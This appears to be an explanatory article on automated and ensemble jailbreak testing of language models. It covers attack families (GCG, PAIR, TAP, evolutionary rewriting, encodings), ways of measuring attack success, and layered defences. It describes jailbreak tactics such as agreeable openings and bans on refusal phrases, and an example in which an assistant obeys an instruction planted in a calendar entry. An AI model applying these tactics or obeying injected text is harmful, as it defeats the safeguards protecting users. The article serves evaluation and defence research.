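# Ensemble attacks in automated jailbreak testing, and how they compare with human red teamers

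## Jailbreaks, red teaming and the attack success rate

Developers train most public large language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a phishing campaign. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply anyway. Searching for jailbreaks is part of red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system on behalf of its developer or an evaluator. Any single program finds only some of the inputs that work, so testers often run several automated attacks side by side or merge several tactics into one prompt. Both count as ensemble attacks. Anyone who evaluates a defence needs to know how many of the working inputs an ensemble finds, and whether skilled people would still succeed where it failed.

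### What safety training does

Learning to continue text does not in itself teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so developers add safety training. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers tried to make a model misbehave in conversation, and at each turn they picked the more harmful of two candidate replies. Anthropic used these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to give harmful replies low scores. It then used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model until its replies scored well. The preference model also had to reward helpfulness, because a model can be harmless by refusing everything.

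The training partly worked. The team compared four kinds of model in sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, and only the kind trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as it grew. But such training produces a tendency to refuse, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this makes harmful answers improbable without ruling them out. That hypothesis matters a good deal when an attacker can try more than once.

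### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user to get round restrictions on the model's output. The attacker keeps the same request but changes its presentation by wrapping it in a story, disguising its wording or building up to it in small steps. How much this helps varies greatly from model to model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with harmful requests, first as written and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the reworked requests than to the plain ones, perhaps because they recognised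 the disguise or could not make out the underlying request.

A prompt injection exploits a different weakness. An application gives its model the developer's instructions, the user's request and any material the model has fetched as one sequence of text, separated only by markers. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose user asks who else is coming to an event. The assistant opens the calendar entry, finds an attacker's instruction to email a stranger, and sends the email. This is an indirect injection, because the attacker put the instruction in material the model fetched. In a direct injection, the user types the text that overrides the developer's instructions.

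Jailbreaks and injections overlap. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines a jailbreak by its goal and target (content that the model's safety training should block) and an injection by its mechanism (untrusted text that overrides trusted instructions). Talking a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor is an injection, even though nothing harmful comes of it. Coaxing forbidden content out of a bare model, with no application around it, is a jailbreak that overrides nobody's instructions. The difference also affects measurement. When an injection aims at an action, such as sending an email, a program can check whether it happened, but it takes judgement to decide whether a jailbroken answer contains what the attacker wanted.

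### Red teaming by people and by programs

Some red teamers work for the developer, while others are domain specialists, academic groups, firms that sell the service, or members of the public competing for a bounty. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company uses outsiders because they bring knowledge of fields such as law or medicine, their independence makes the results more credible, and they find problems that no existing test measures. For example, red teamers discovered that GPT-4o's speech mode would sometimes unintentionally imitate the user's voice.

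Human red teamers are slow, though, and some produce far more attacks than others. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, 324 crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks, and about 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *HarmBench* that manual work cannot explore the full range of situations a model might meet, which is the usual argument for automation. A program can also repeat the same attacks on every new version of a model, overnight and at a known cost.

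Developers combine human and automated red teaming. OpenAI's testers may write a first set of prompts by hand, a model then generates more from them, and findings from people become automated tests for later models. In November 2026 Scale AI, a data company that sells red teaming, described another combination. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports on 1,849 prompts that people wrote and a language model graded. The weakest of six models, an open-weight one, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. A fixed list of prompts can reveal little more about models that refuse this reliably, so attacks that search for successful prompts become more interesting.

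### The main families of automated attack

The attacks a tester can run depend first on their access to the model. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and its gradients, which measure how small changes affect the model's output. A black-box attack uses only the model's answers.

Gradient search requires white-box access to the model. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The tester adds a string of arbitrary tokens to the request and chooses a target response, typically an opening in which the model agrees to help. Gradients indicate which token swaps should make that opening more probable. The program tries a batch of swaps, keeps the best, and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG with 20 adjustable tokens for 250 rounds, with 512 candidates per round. AutoPrompt, an older method based on the same principle, considers swaps at one position at a time, while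 GCG considers swaps at all positions. The resulting strings usually look like gibberish. It is unclear whether gradients justify the computation they require. In attacks on a small model acting as an agent, Hofer and colleagues found a success rate of about 33% with random swaps, compared with 25% with gradients.

Evolutionary rewriting starts from jailbreaks that people have already written. A program mutates them, keeps the variants that do best and repeats the process. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which also recombines parts of good prompts, and needs white-box access. GPTFuzzer applies random mutations, uses a language model to help assess the results, and needs only black-box access. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks of this kind often succeed and transfer well to other models, but that even lightweight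 detectors stopped them completely, because prompts derived from the same few originals resemble one another.

A third family of attacks uses a language model to rewrite prompts. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, a judge model scores the answer, and the attacker model revises its prompt based on the score. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) follows several lines of revision at once and drops the weak ones. Hofer and colleagues began with three starting points, made three variations of each surviving prompt, kept at most eight, and stopped after five levels. The prompts were in ordinary but insistent English. On a small open-weight model, TAP's injections succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG's 24.1%, although TAP used only the model's answers.

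Fixed transformations apply the same operation to every request, without any search. The program translates the request into a language that safety training covered only lightly, encodes it, or splits it into innocuous-looking fragments. These transformations take almost no compute and do not change in response to a refusal.

A tester without white-box access can still use gradient search through a transfer attack, which means optimising the string on an open model and then sending it to the closed one. Hofer and colleagues tried this against GPT-5 and succeeded less than 1% of the time. Testers of closed models therefore rely mostly on the black-box families of attack.

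### HarmBench and the terms of a test

To compare attacks, testers need a common list of harmful requests, called behaviours, that the attacker tries to get the model to fulfil. The usual list is HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2024. It has 510 behaviours, of which 400 are text only and 110 include an image. They cover seven subjects, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. Of the text behaviours, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material and 100 come with a supporting document, so a search engine would be little help to the attacker. HarmBench is old for such a fast-moving field, but *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still treats it as a standard framework.

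HarmBench compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. No attack worked well on all the models, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. The paper also describes a model trained to resist GCG. GCG's success rate was 5.9% on this model, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat, but the training helped less against PAIR and TAP, which work differently. These results are the basic argument for running more than one attack.

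Jailbreak tests also differ in the length of the attack. A single-turn attack consists of one message, while a multi-turn attack spreads over a conversation and may split a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless. The MLCommons benchmark is single-turn. Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly used between one and four turns.

Another is the query budget, the number of times the attacker may call the target model. Nguyen and colleagues tested configurations whose budgets are hard to treat as equal. PAIR could get up to nine answers per behaviour from the target, and a simpler rewriting attack could get up to 25. GCG submitted a single final answer for scoring, after 250 rounds of computation on the model itself.

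The judge comes last. It is the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success. HarmBench uses a language model trained for the purpose, with a separate text-matching check for copyrighted material. Except in copyright cases, it counts any clear attempt at the harmful task, even malicious code that would not run, because the aim is to measure the tested model's willingness rather than its skill. Other judges apply different standards, and the choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues reported a 96.0% success rate for translation attacks when they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing.

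### Two ways to count a success

The term attack success rate (ASR) can refer to at least two quantities. ASR per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. ASR per behaviour is the share of behaviours on which at least one attempt succeeded. The two are equal if the attacker makes a single attempt at each behaviour, but the difference between them can grow with each further attempt.

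Suppose a tester takes ten behaviours and runs the same attack ten times on each, 100 attempts in all. Six attempts succeed, each on a different behaviour. The ASR per attempt is 6%, and the ASR per behaviour is 60%. If all six successes had fallen on one behaviour, the ASR per attempt would still be 6%, but the ASR per behaviour would be 10%. Converting one figure to the other therefore requires knowing how the successes were spread across behaviours.

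If attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with p at 1%, 90 attempts give the attacker a chance of about 60%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extend the calculation to 392 attempts, a number from a published attack, and get 98%, even though each attempt is still only 1% likely to succeed.

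In practice, p varies between behaviours. Chouldechova and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from two Llama 2 models while varying how randomly the models chose words. The average ASR per attempt stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the ASR per behaviour, over 49 samples, climbed as randomness increased. More randomness had lowered the odds of success for many requests while raising others from practically zero to slightly above it, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

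Repeating a harmful request can work even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 fifty harmful requests in their original wording. With one answer per request, their stricter judge found no successes. With 100 answers per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests, while a rough reading by hand put the figure at 42%. An attack's ASR per behaviour over many attempts is therefore evidence that its technique works only if it exceeds the ASR from plain repetition.

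The gap is just as visible on a stronger model. Hofer and colleagues tested two versions of TAP on GPT-5, one that wrote a new injection for each task and one that looked for a single injection to fit many tasks. Their success rates per attempt were 4.5% and 4.7%. Over four runs, the first broke about 14% of the test cases at least once and the second broke 30.0%. The per-attempt rates are useful for estimating how often a casual attacker succeeds, but the four-run rates are closer to the risk for a service where attackers can keep trying.

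## Counting a success when any attack works

The simplest ensemble attack runs every attack on every behaviour and counts a success wherever at least one works. Jailbreak testers took this rule from research on image classifiers, where it showed that many published defences were much weaker than reported.

### AutoAttack and image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. By 2020 researchers had proposed many defences against such images, and other researchers had broken most of them. Weak testing was part of the problem. Most papers relied on a single attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. PGD can fail even when the defence is weak. For example, if a classifier is extremely confident, the computed gradient can round to zero,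 which leaves the attack with no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks on image classifiers. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) that set the step size automatically and use different objectives. FAB looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's answer, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. All four have fixed settings, so a tester cannot weaken the test by tuning them badly. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still gets right under all four.

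Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent defence papers, excluding defences that add randomness. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack that required far more computation.

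Croce and Hein give two reasons to vary the attacks. One attack may fail badly on a classifier that another can break, and two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. The first reason mattered more in their main results. On one classifier with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut the accuracy to 20.44% and the four attacks together cut it to 18.50%. The ensemble never beat its best member by more than about 2.2 points, but the best member changed from model to model, so a tester could not have known in advance which one to run.

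Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and it became the standard test. They did not present it as the strongest possible attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard that lists more than 120 defended models, with each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and, separately, its best known accuracy.

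Jailbreak testing has no standard attack. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that such an attack must need only black-box access, work against any arrangement of filters and run efficiently, and that no earlier method met all three requirements. Testers therefore assemble their own sets of attacks, and their results depend on which attacks they include.

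### Union coverage and its bounds

Union coverage is the share of behaviours on which at least one attack in a set succeeds. If S₁ is the set of behaviours that attack 1 breaks, S₂ the set that attack 2 breaks, and so on up to k attacks, then for n behaviours:

union coverage = |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₖ| / n

The separate ASRs (per behaviour, on the same list) fix only a range for this number:

max(ASRᵢ) ≤ union coverage ≤ min(1, ΣASRᵢ)

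The union equals the best single ASR when the weaker attacks break nothing that the best one missed. It equals the sum when no two attacks break the same behaviour, which is possible only if the sum is at most 1. A useful reference point is what would happen if the attacks failed independently, so that one attack's failure on a behaviour said nothing about the others' chances. The probability that all of them fail is then the product of their failure rates, which gives:

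union coverage under independence = 1 − ∏(1 − ASRᵢ)

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, provide data for checking this prediction against a measured union. They ran PAIR on 100 HarmBench behaviours. PAIR comes with three templates that tell its attacker model which strategy to use: role play, logical appeal or endorsement by an authority. On Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, the three templates had ASRs of 19%, 17% and 24% after one round. If the templates succeeded independently, the union would be 1 − (0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76), or 48.9%, and the measured union was 48%. After three rounds, the ASRs were 53%, 55% and 69%. The predicted union was then 1 − (0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31), or 93.4%, but the measured union was 88%. Results on Qwen3-0.6B, an even smaller model, followed the same pattern.

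| Target and rounds | ASRs of the three templates | Possible range of the union | Union if independent | Measured union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 1 round | 19%, 17%, 24% | 24–60% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B, 2 rounds | 42%, 31%, 47% | 47–100% | 78.8% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B, 3 rounds | 53%, 55%, 69% | 69–100% | 93.4% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 1 round | 28%, 31%, 35% | 35–94% | 67.7% | 66% |
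| Qwen3-0.6B, 2 rounds | 53%, 56%, 61% | 61–100% | 91.9% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3 rounds | 61%, 64%, 75% | 75–100% | 96.5% | 93% |

The five-point gap is large relative to the number of behaviours that remain. If the templates failed independently, between six and seven of the 100 behaviours should have survived all three rounds on Mistral-7B, but 12 did. This is probably because some requests are harder than others for every template, so when one template fails, the next is more likely to fail too.

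### What another attack adds

An attack's own ASR is a poor guide to its value in an ensemble, which depends on how often it succeeds on behaviours where the other attacks fail. An attack with an ASR of 60% adds nothing if the ensemble already covers all its successes, while one with an ASR of 5% adds five percentage points if all its successes are new.

In the three-round test on Mistral-7B, the authority template alone broke 69 behaviours and missed 31. If failures were independent, the other two templates, with ASRs of 53% and 55%, would together have broken about 24 of those 31, but they broke 19. That is still a substantial gain, but later attacks are left with a harder set of behaviours than the first, so an estimate based on their ASRs over the whole list will usually be too high.

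Some of the gain may also have come from repeated attempts. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, ran a PAIR-style attack twice on the same 100 behaviours, changing only the random seed. Each run broke 72 behaviours on the undefended model, but about a quarter of the behaviours changed outcome between runs. Because the totals were equal, roughly 12 must have changed in each direction, so the two runs together broke about 84, which is 12 points above the ASR of either run alone. Attributing an ensemble's coverage to variety therefore requires comparing it with the best single attack run the same number of times. The three-template experiment lacks this control.

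Calculating a union requires the outcome for every attack on every behaviour. As Maple and colleagues point out, papers that test several settings of an attack usually publish only an ASR for each setting. From these rates, a reader can calculate bounds on the union but cannot tell whether the settings broke the same behaviours.

### Variants of a single attack

Combining variants of a single attack also raises the ASR. Maple and colleagues also tested bijection learning, which uses examples to teach the target model a private code and then sends the harmful request in that code. They tried 36 variants, which differed in how many letters the code leaves unchanged and how many teaching examples the model sees. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best variant had an ASR of 17%, but at least one variant worked on 43% of the behaviours. On Mistral-7B, the best variant had an ASR of 81%, and at least one variant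 worked on 100% of the behaviours.

To describe how far a headline figure is from typical performance, they propose the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM):

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

A VSM of 0 means all variants do equally well, and one near 1 means the best variant is far above the average. For bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B, the mean ASR was 2.69%, so the VSM was (17 − 2.69)/17, or 0.84. On Mistral-7B it was 0.80. PAIR was less sensitive, with a VSM of 0.43 on Mistral-7B and 0.31 on Qwen3-0.6B over nine combinations of template and number of rounds.

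The VSM depends heavily on which variants the tester includes. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 variants never succeeded. Dropping them would raise the mean ASR to about 8.1% and lower the VSM from 0.84 to 0.52, but would not change the best ASR or the union. Maple and colleagues ask researchers to list the variants they tested, and the VSM is hard to interpret without that list.

The list also shows that the Mistral-7B variant with the 81% ASR leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so it does not encode the request. The six variants of this kind, which differ only in the number of teaching examples, together covered 95% of the behaviours, and the 30 variants that did change letters added the last five points. The 100% union is therefore strong evidence that Mistral-7B is easy to jailbreak, but it does little to show that the code is the reason. A baseline of plain requests, repeated as often, would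 help to show how much the code contributes.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the 36 variants also overlapped far more than PAIR's templates did. If the variants had failed independently, their individual ASRs would have given a union of about 64%, but the measured union was 43%. Adding more settings of the same attack can make an ensemble look much more varied than it is.

An attacker who can try every variant will do as well as the union, while one who picks a variant blindly will on average do only as well as the mean. This responds to the objection that the best ASR already describes what a capable attacker can do. Maple and colleagues accept that the best ASR is the right summary of the strongest single variant.

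### A larger ensemble and cheap substitutes for it

Bigger ensembles combine attacks from different families. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) built what they call a synthetic red-teamer from six attacks: GCG, AmpleGCG (a model trained to write GCG-style strings), BEAST (which also adds a string of tokens to the request), AutoDAN, PAIR and a collection of jailbreaks written by people. They also kept the intermediate prompts that a search would normally discard, for a total of 727 prompts per harmful request, with 450 from GCG and AmpleGCG and only 25 from PAIR. The team tested 300 requests on 33 open models, most of them small, making more than 7 million attempts. They counted a request as broken if any of its 727 prompts worked.

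The ensemble's attack success rate was close to 100% on the least robust models. Requests in their original wording generally succeeded less than 5% of the time on the other models. Since the ensemble took about half an hour per request on a high-end graphics processor, the team examined whether tests that needed less computing could predict its results.

Three tests were compared as predictors of the ensemble's attack success rate (ASR). Direct prompting sends the plain request once. Prefilling starts the model's answer with words of agreement and lets the model continue. An embedding-space attack changes the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which requires white-box access and has no equivalent in ordinary text. Direct prompting came closest to the ensemble's ranking of models from different families. The rank correlation between its ASR and the ensemble's was 0.94, where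 1 would mean an identical order, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. Embedding-space attacks better predicted how much the ensemble's ASR differed between models, with a linear correlation of 0.87.

So tests that need little compute predicted which models the ensemble would break most often. They are therefore useful for choosing among versions of a model during training, when a developer may have dozens to compare. They are less useful for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because a model with a direct-prompting ASR of 1% can have a much higher ensemble ASR. Rankings from direct prompting also became unreliable with fewer than about 50 requests, because several robust models would then score zero. Beyer and colleagues expect the necessary number of requests to grow as models improve.

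Simple tests can also be misleading about defences. Bayoumi and colleagues compared two ways of adding safety instructions to a prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. With one fixed prompt per behaviour, the ASRs were 8.0% and 7.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When an attacker model could make up to ten attempts, the ASRs rose to 16.3% and 31.3%, so the defence that had looked slightly better failed about twice as often as the other.

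### What a union can overstate and what it can miss

If any of hundreds of answers can make a behaviour count as broken, the judge only has to mark one harmless answer as harmful to create a false success, a problem that Nguyen and colleagues also raise. Suppose a judge makes this mistake on one harmless answer in 1,000, independently each time. Over 727 harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.999^727, or about 52%. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, but even an accurate judge can badly inflate the union success rate of a large ensemble. Beyer and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring two judge models to agree.

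To estimate the inflation, Limbach and colleagues had one of their team read a sample of the answers that the judge had marked as harmful and estimate the share, p, that really were. They then counted a behaviour with K marked answers as 1 − (1 − p)^K of a success instead of a full one. If p is 0.5, a behaviour with one marked answer counts as 0.5 and a behaviour with four counts as 0.94. Automated judging had overstated the ASR by as much as 213%, so the judged figure could be more than three times the corrected one.

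False successes make the union success rate too high as a measure of what attackers can achieve, and missing attacks make it too low. If the judge is right, a union success rate of 40% shows that an attacker can break at least 40% of the behaviours. Another attack might break many of the remaining 60%.

The shortfall can be large. Limbach and colleagues tested seven attack configurations on a version of Llama 3 8B trained with a defence called circuit breakers. On 60 behaviours, the configurations reached ASRs of 0%, 0%, 0%, 5%, 5%, 13% and 32%. These add up to 55%, so their union could not have exceeded that. A new attack, which trains an attacker model on the prompts that the judge scored highest, reached 62% alone. The hand check lowered the new attack's figure considerably on this model, so the true margin is uncertain, but the attack still did clearly better than the untrained version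 of the same attacker. An evaluator who had run only the seven older configurations would have had no sign that they missed so much.

Removing attacks from an ensemble has similar risks, because an attack that adds little on one model may add a lot on the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared attack families on three Claude models, counting success per attempt. On Fable 5, tree search succeeded on 5.02% of attempts and a one-shot persuasion attack on 0.42%. On its successor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 8.75% and 7.63%. A tester who had dropped the persuasion attack after the Fable 5 result would have lost one of the effective attacks that take the least effort to run on the newer model.

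A fixed set of attacks is therefore most informative when a model fails. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, takes this position. The team ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on leading models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show that known, accessible attacks work on the first two models, but they do not guarantee that the other two are secure, particularly as the test left out attacks that search against the live model.

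### Defences in combination

Defenders can apply the same rule by running several filters and blocking a request if any one of them flags it. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested such combinations with 19 attacks and 15 defences. Some of the defences filter the request, some add to or change it, and some filter the model's answer.

To account for repeated attempts, they gave each category of attack a fixed query budget, so an attack with many variants got fewer tries with each one. A goal counted as broken if any try succeeded. They also sent plain harmful requests under the same budgets. With 80 tries, plain requests broke 98% of the goals on Vicuna, an older open model, and 11% on GPT-4o. Several well-known persona jailbreaks, which ask the model to play an unrestricted character, did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

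Luo and Han then chose five effective attacks and measured how much each defence reduced their ASRs. No single defence was best in every respect, and filters at the same stage blocked some of the same attacks. Two answer filters cut ASR by 67.0% and 70.8% when used separately, and by 83.7% together. Adding a third filter raised the reduction to 86.7%, and adding a fourth raised it only to 87.6%. Combining defences from different stages worked better. The table shows results for the three combinations they recommend, first on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and then on two newer small models with a different set of harmful requests.

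| Priority | Defences | Cut in ASR, older models | Cut in ASR, GPT-5.4-mini | Cut in ASR, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two request filters, a safety reminder, three answer filters | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Usefulness | Two request filters, two answer filters | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Low memory | Two request filters | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% |

These cuts are relative, so a 97.4% cut would reduce the number of goals an attack breaks from 90 out of 100 to two or three. In the original tests, the three combinations also lowered a standard score for the quality of ordinary answers by 7.8% to 9.6%. On GPT-5.4-mini, the most secure combination rejected 7.6% of harmless prompts worded to look suspicious, while the undefended model answered all of them.

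The attacks in this test were all single-turn, and Luo and Han chose them because they succeeded on undefended models. The results therefore do not cover an attacker who designs prompts to get past these particular filters. They also do not cover the strongest commercial models, on which the attacks almost never worked in pilot runs, so an added defence could have lowered the success rate only slightly.

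Bayoumi and colleagues tested a simpler layered defence against an attacker who could retry. The defence adds two kinds of safety instruction to the prompt and then has the model check its own answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, with one fixed prompt per behaviour, it lowered the ASR from 34.0% to 9.7%, a relative cut of 71%. When an attacker model could make up to ten attempts at each behaviour, it lowered the ASR from 74.3% to 45.0%, a relative cut of only 39%.

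The two kinds of safety instruction in that defence failed on many of the same behaviours, which largely explains why combining them added little. Of the behaviours that the persistent attacker broke under one kind, 73% also broke under the other. On the fixed prompts, using both instructions instead of the better one lowered the ASR by just two points, from 20.3% to 18.3%, and the check on the answer lowered it further to 9.7%. The check depends on how well the model detects its own harmful output, which differs between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same defence held up much better, with a relative cut in ASR of 82% on the fixed prompts and 75% against ten attempts.

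## Combining several tactics in one prompt

An ensemble can also combine its tactics in one message. For example, a tester might translate a request, place it in a story and ask for the answer in an unusual format. The combination is a new attack, and testers can't calculate its success rate from the success rates of the individual tactics.

Running two attacks separately always covers at least as many behaviours as running the better one alone. Combining them in one prompt doesn't guarantee this, and the combined prompt's ASR can be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever the separate ASRs are. The combined prompt may succeed where both tactics fail on their own, because each removes a different obstacle, or it may fail where one of them would have worked, for example because an encoding garbles the story around the request.

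The share of behaviours on which at least one tactic works alone can't exceed the sum of the tactics' separate ASRs. If the combined prompt's ASR is higher than that sum, the excess must come from behaviours on which no single tactic worked.

### How the number of combinations grows

If order matters, the number of ways to apply k different tactics from a stock of n is:

n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1) = n! / (n − k)!

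The order of tactics often matters, since translating a whole story is different from writing a story around a translated request. The table shows the number of possible combinations for three sizes of tactic collection that researchers have used.

| Tactics per prompt | From 12 tactics | From 67 tactics | From 5,688 tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 67 | 5,688 |
| 2 | 132 | 4,422 | 32.3 million |
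| 3 | 1,320 | 287,430 | 184 billion |
| 4 | 11,880 | 18.4 million | 1.05 quadrillion |

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 tactics on 520 harmful requests and three models, for a total of 205,920 tests. Testing all ordered triples would have required about 2.06 million.

The actual number of combinations also depends on which tactics fit together. Timm and colleagues divide their 67 tactics into 23 that carry the request, 21 additions such as personas or appeals to authority, 17 transformations such as encodings, and six fixed follow-up messages. Each jailbreak uses one carrier, any number of additions, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. These rules alone would allow 23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 combinations, or about 6 billion, but some tactics are incompatible, which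 leaves hundreds of millions. The team ran 1,000 random jailbreaks, less than 0.001% of the possible ones.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) propose in *Jailbroken* that safety training fails in two ways, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. This influential explanation of why jailbreaks work also gives a reason to combine them.

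Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests. A prompt can set these aims against each other, for example by asking the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Training has rewarded the model for following instructions that look harmless, and a refusal is unlikely to follow an agreeable opening. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, the ASR on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. Another tactic is to forbid the usual wording of refusals.

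Mismatched generalisation happens because a model's general training covers many more kinds of text than its safety training. A large model may learn to read an encoding from examples on the web, while its safety training contains few or no encoded requests. It can then understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it.

Because the two failures differ, one tactic can make up for another's weakness. A model that has decoded a disguised request may still refuse it unless the prompt also makes refusal unlikely. Pressure to comply may fail when a request is plainly harmful but succeed when the model does not recognise the harm.

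Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming, and labelled the answers by hand. The larger combinations in the table add more tactics to the first three.

| Attack | ASR on GPT-4 | ASR on Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| Encoding | 34% | 38% |
| These three combined | 56% | 66% |
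| With limits on style added | 69% | 84% |
| With website content and format rules added | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

On Claude v1.3, the three tactics used separately could have worked on at most 17 of the 32 requests, even with no overlap. Combined, they worked on 21, so at least four of those requests required the combination. The encoding attack is itself a combination, because it encodes the request and asks for an encoded answer. On GPT-4, encoding only the request worked on three requests and encoding only the answer worked on two, but doing both worked on 11.

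The researchers also tried the strongest combination on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. It had an ASR of 93% on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude v1.3. These results are for models from 2023 and are not estimates for current ones, but they do show that it can be useful to run several combined prompts side by side. On Claude v1.3, the two best combinations had ASRs of 87% and 89%, and at least one of them worked on 99% of the requests.

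The combinations failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model. It gave unclear answers to 91% of the encoded requests, apparently because it could not decode them, while a simple role-play attack succeeded on 97%. A more capable model can follow more elaborate disguises, so Wei and colleagues argue that scaling alone will not solve the problem. They also warn that a filter less capable than the model it protects may miss a disguise that the model understands.

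### Most pairs do not help

Wei and colleagues chose their combinations by hand to exploit known weaknesses, whereas Bugnot and colleagues tested every ordered pair of tactics. A language model rewrote the request using one tactic, then rewrote the result using the other. A pair counted as successful if both tactics were still recognisable in the final prompt and the pair's ASR was higher than that of either tactic alone. Only 5–14% of pairs met both conditions, depending on the target model. No pair had a higher ASR than both of its tactics on all three models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model).

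Rewriting a prompt could destroy an earlier disguise. Pairs that began by scrambling characters rarely left both tactics recognisable, while pairs that included false claims about what is acceptable kept both in about 420 of the 520 prompts on average. Prompts that kept both tactics could still fail. Pairs that joined an instruction to ignore earlier rules with scrambling, translation, encryption or paraphrasing kept both in about 338 prompts on average, but their average ASR was 0.76%.

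Adding a weak tactic could also make a strong one less effective. Fictional framing alone had an ASR of 46.6% to 69.9%, far above any other tactic in the test. Pairing it with a weaker tactic often worked better than the weaker tactic alone, but usually worse than fictional framing alone. A tester who compared the pair only with its weaker member would have reported a benefit from combining them.

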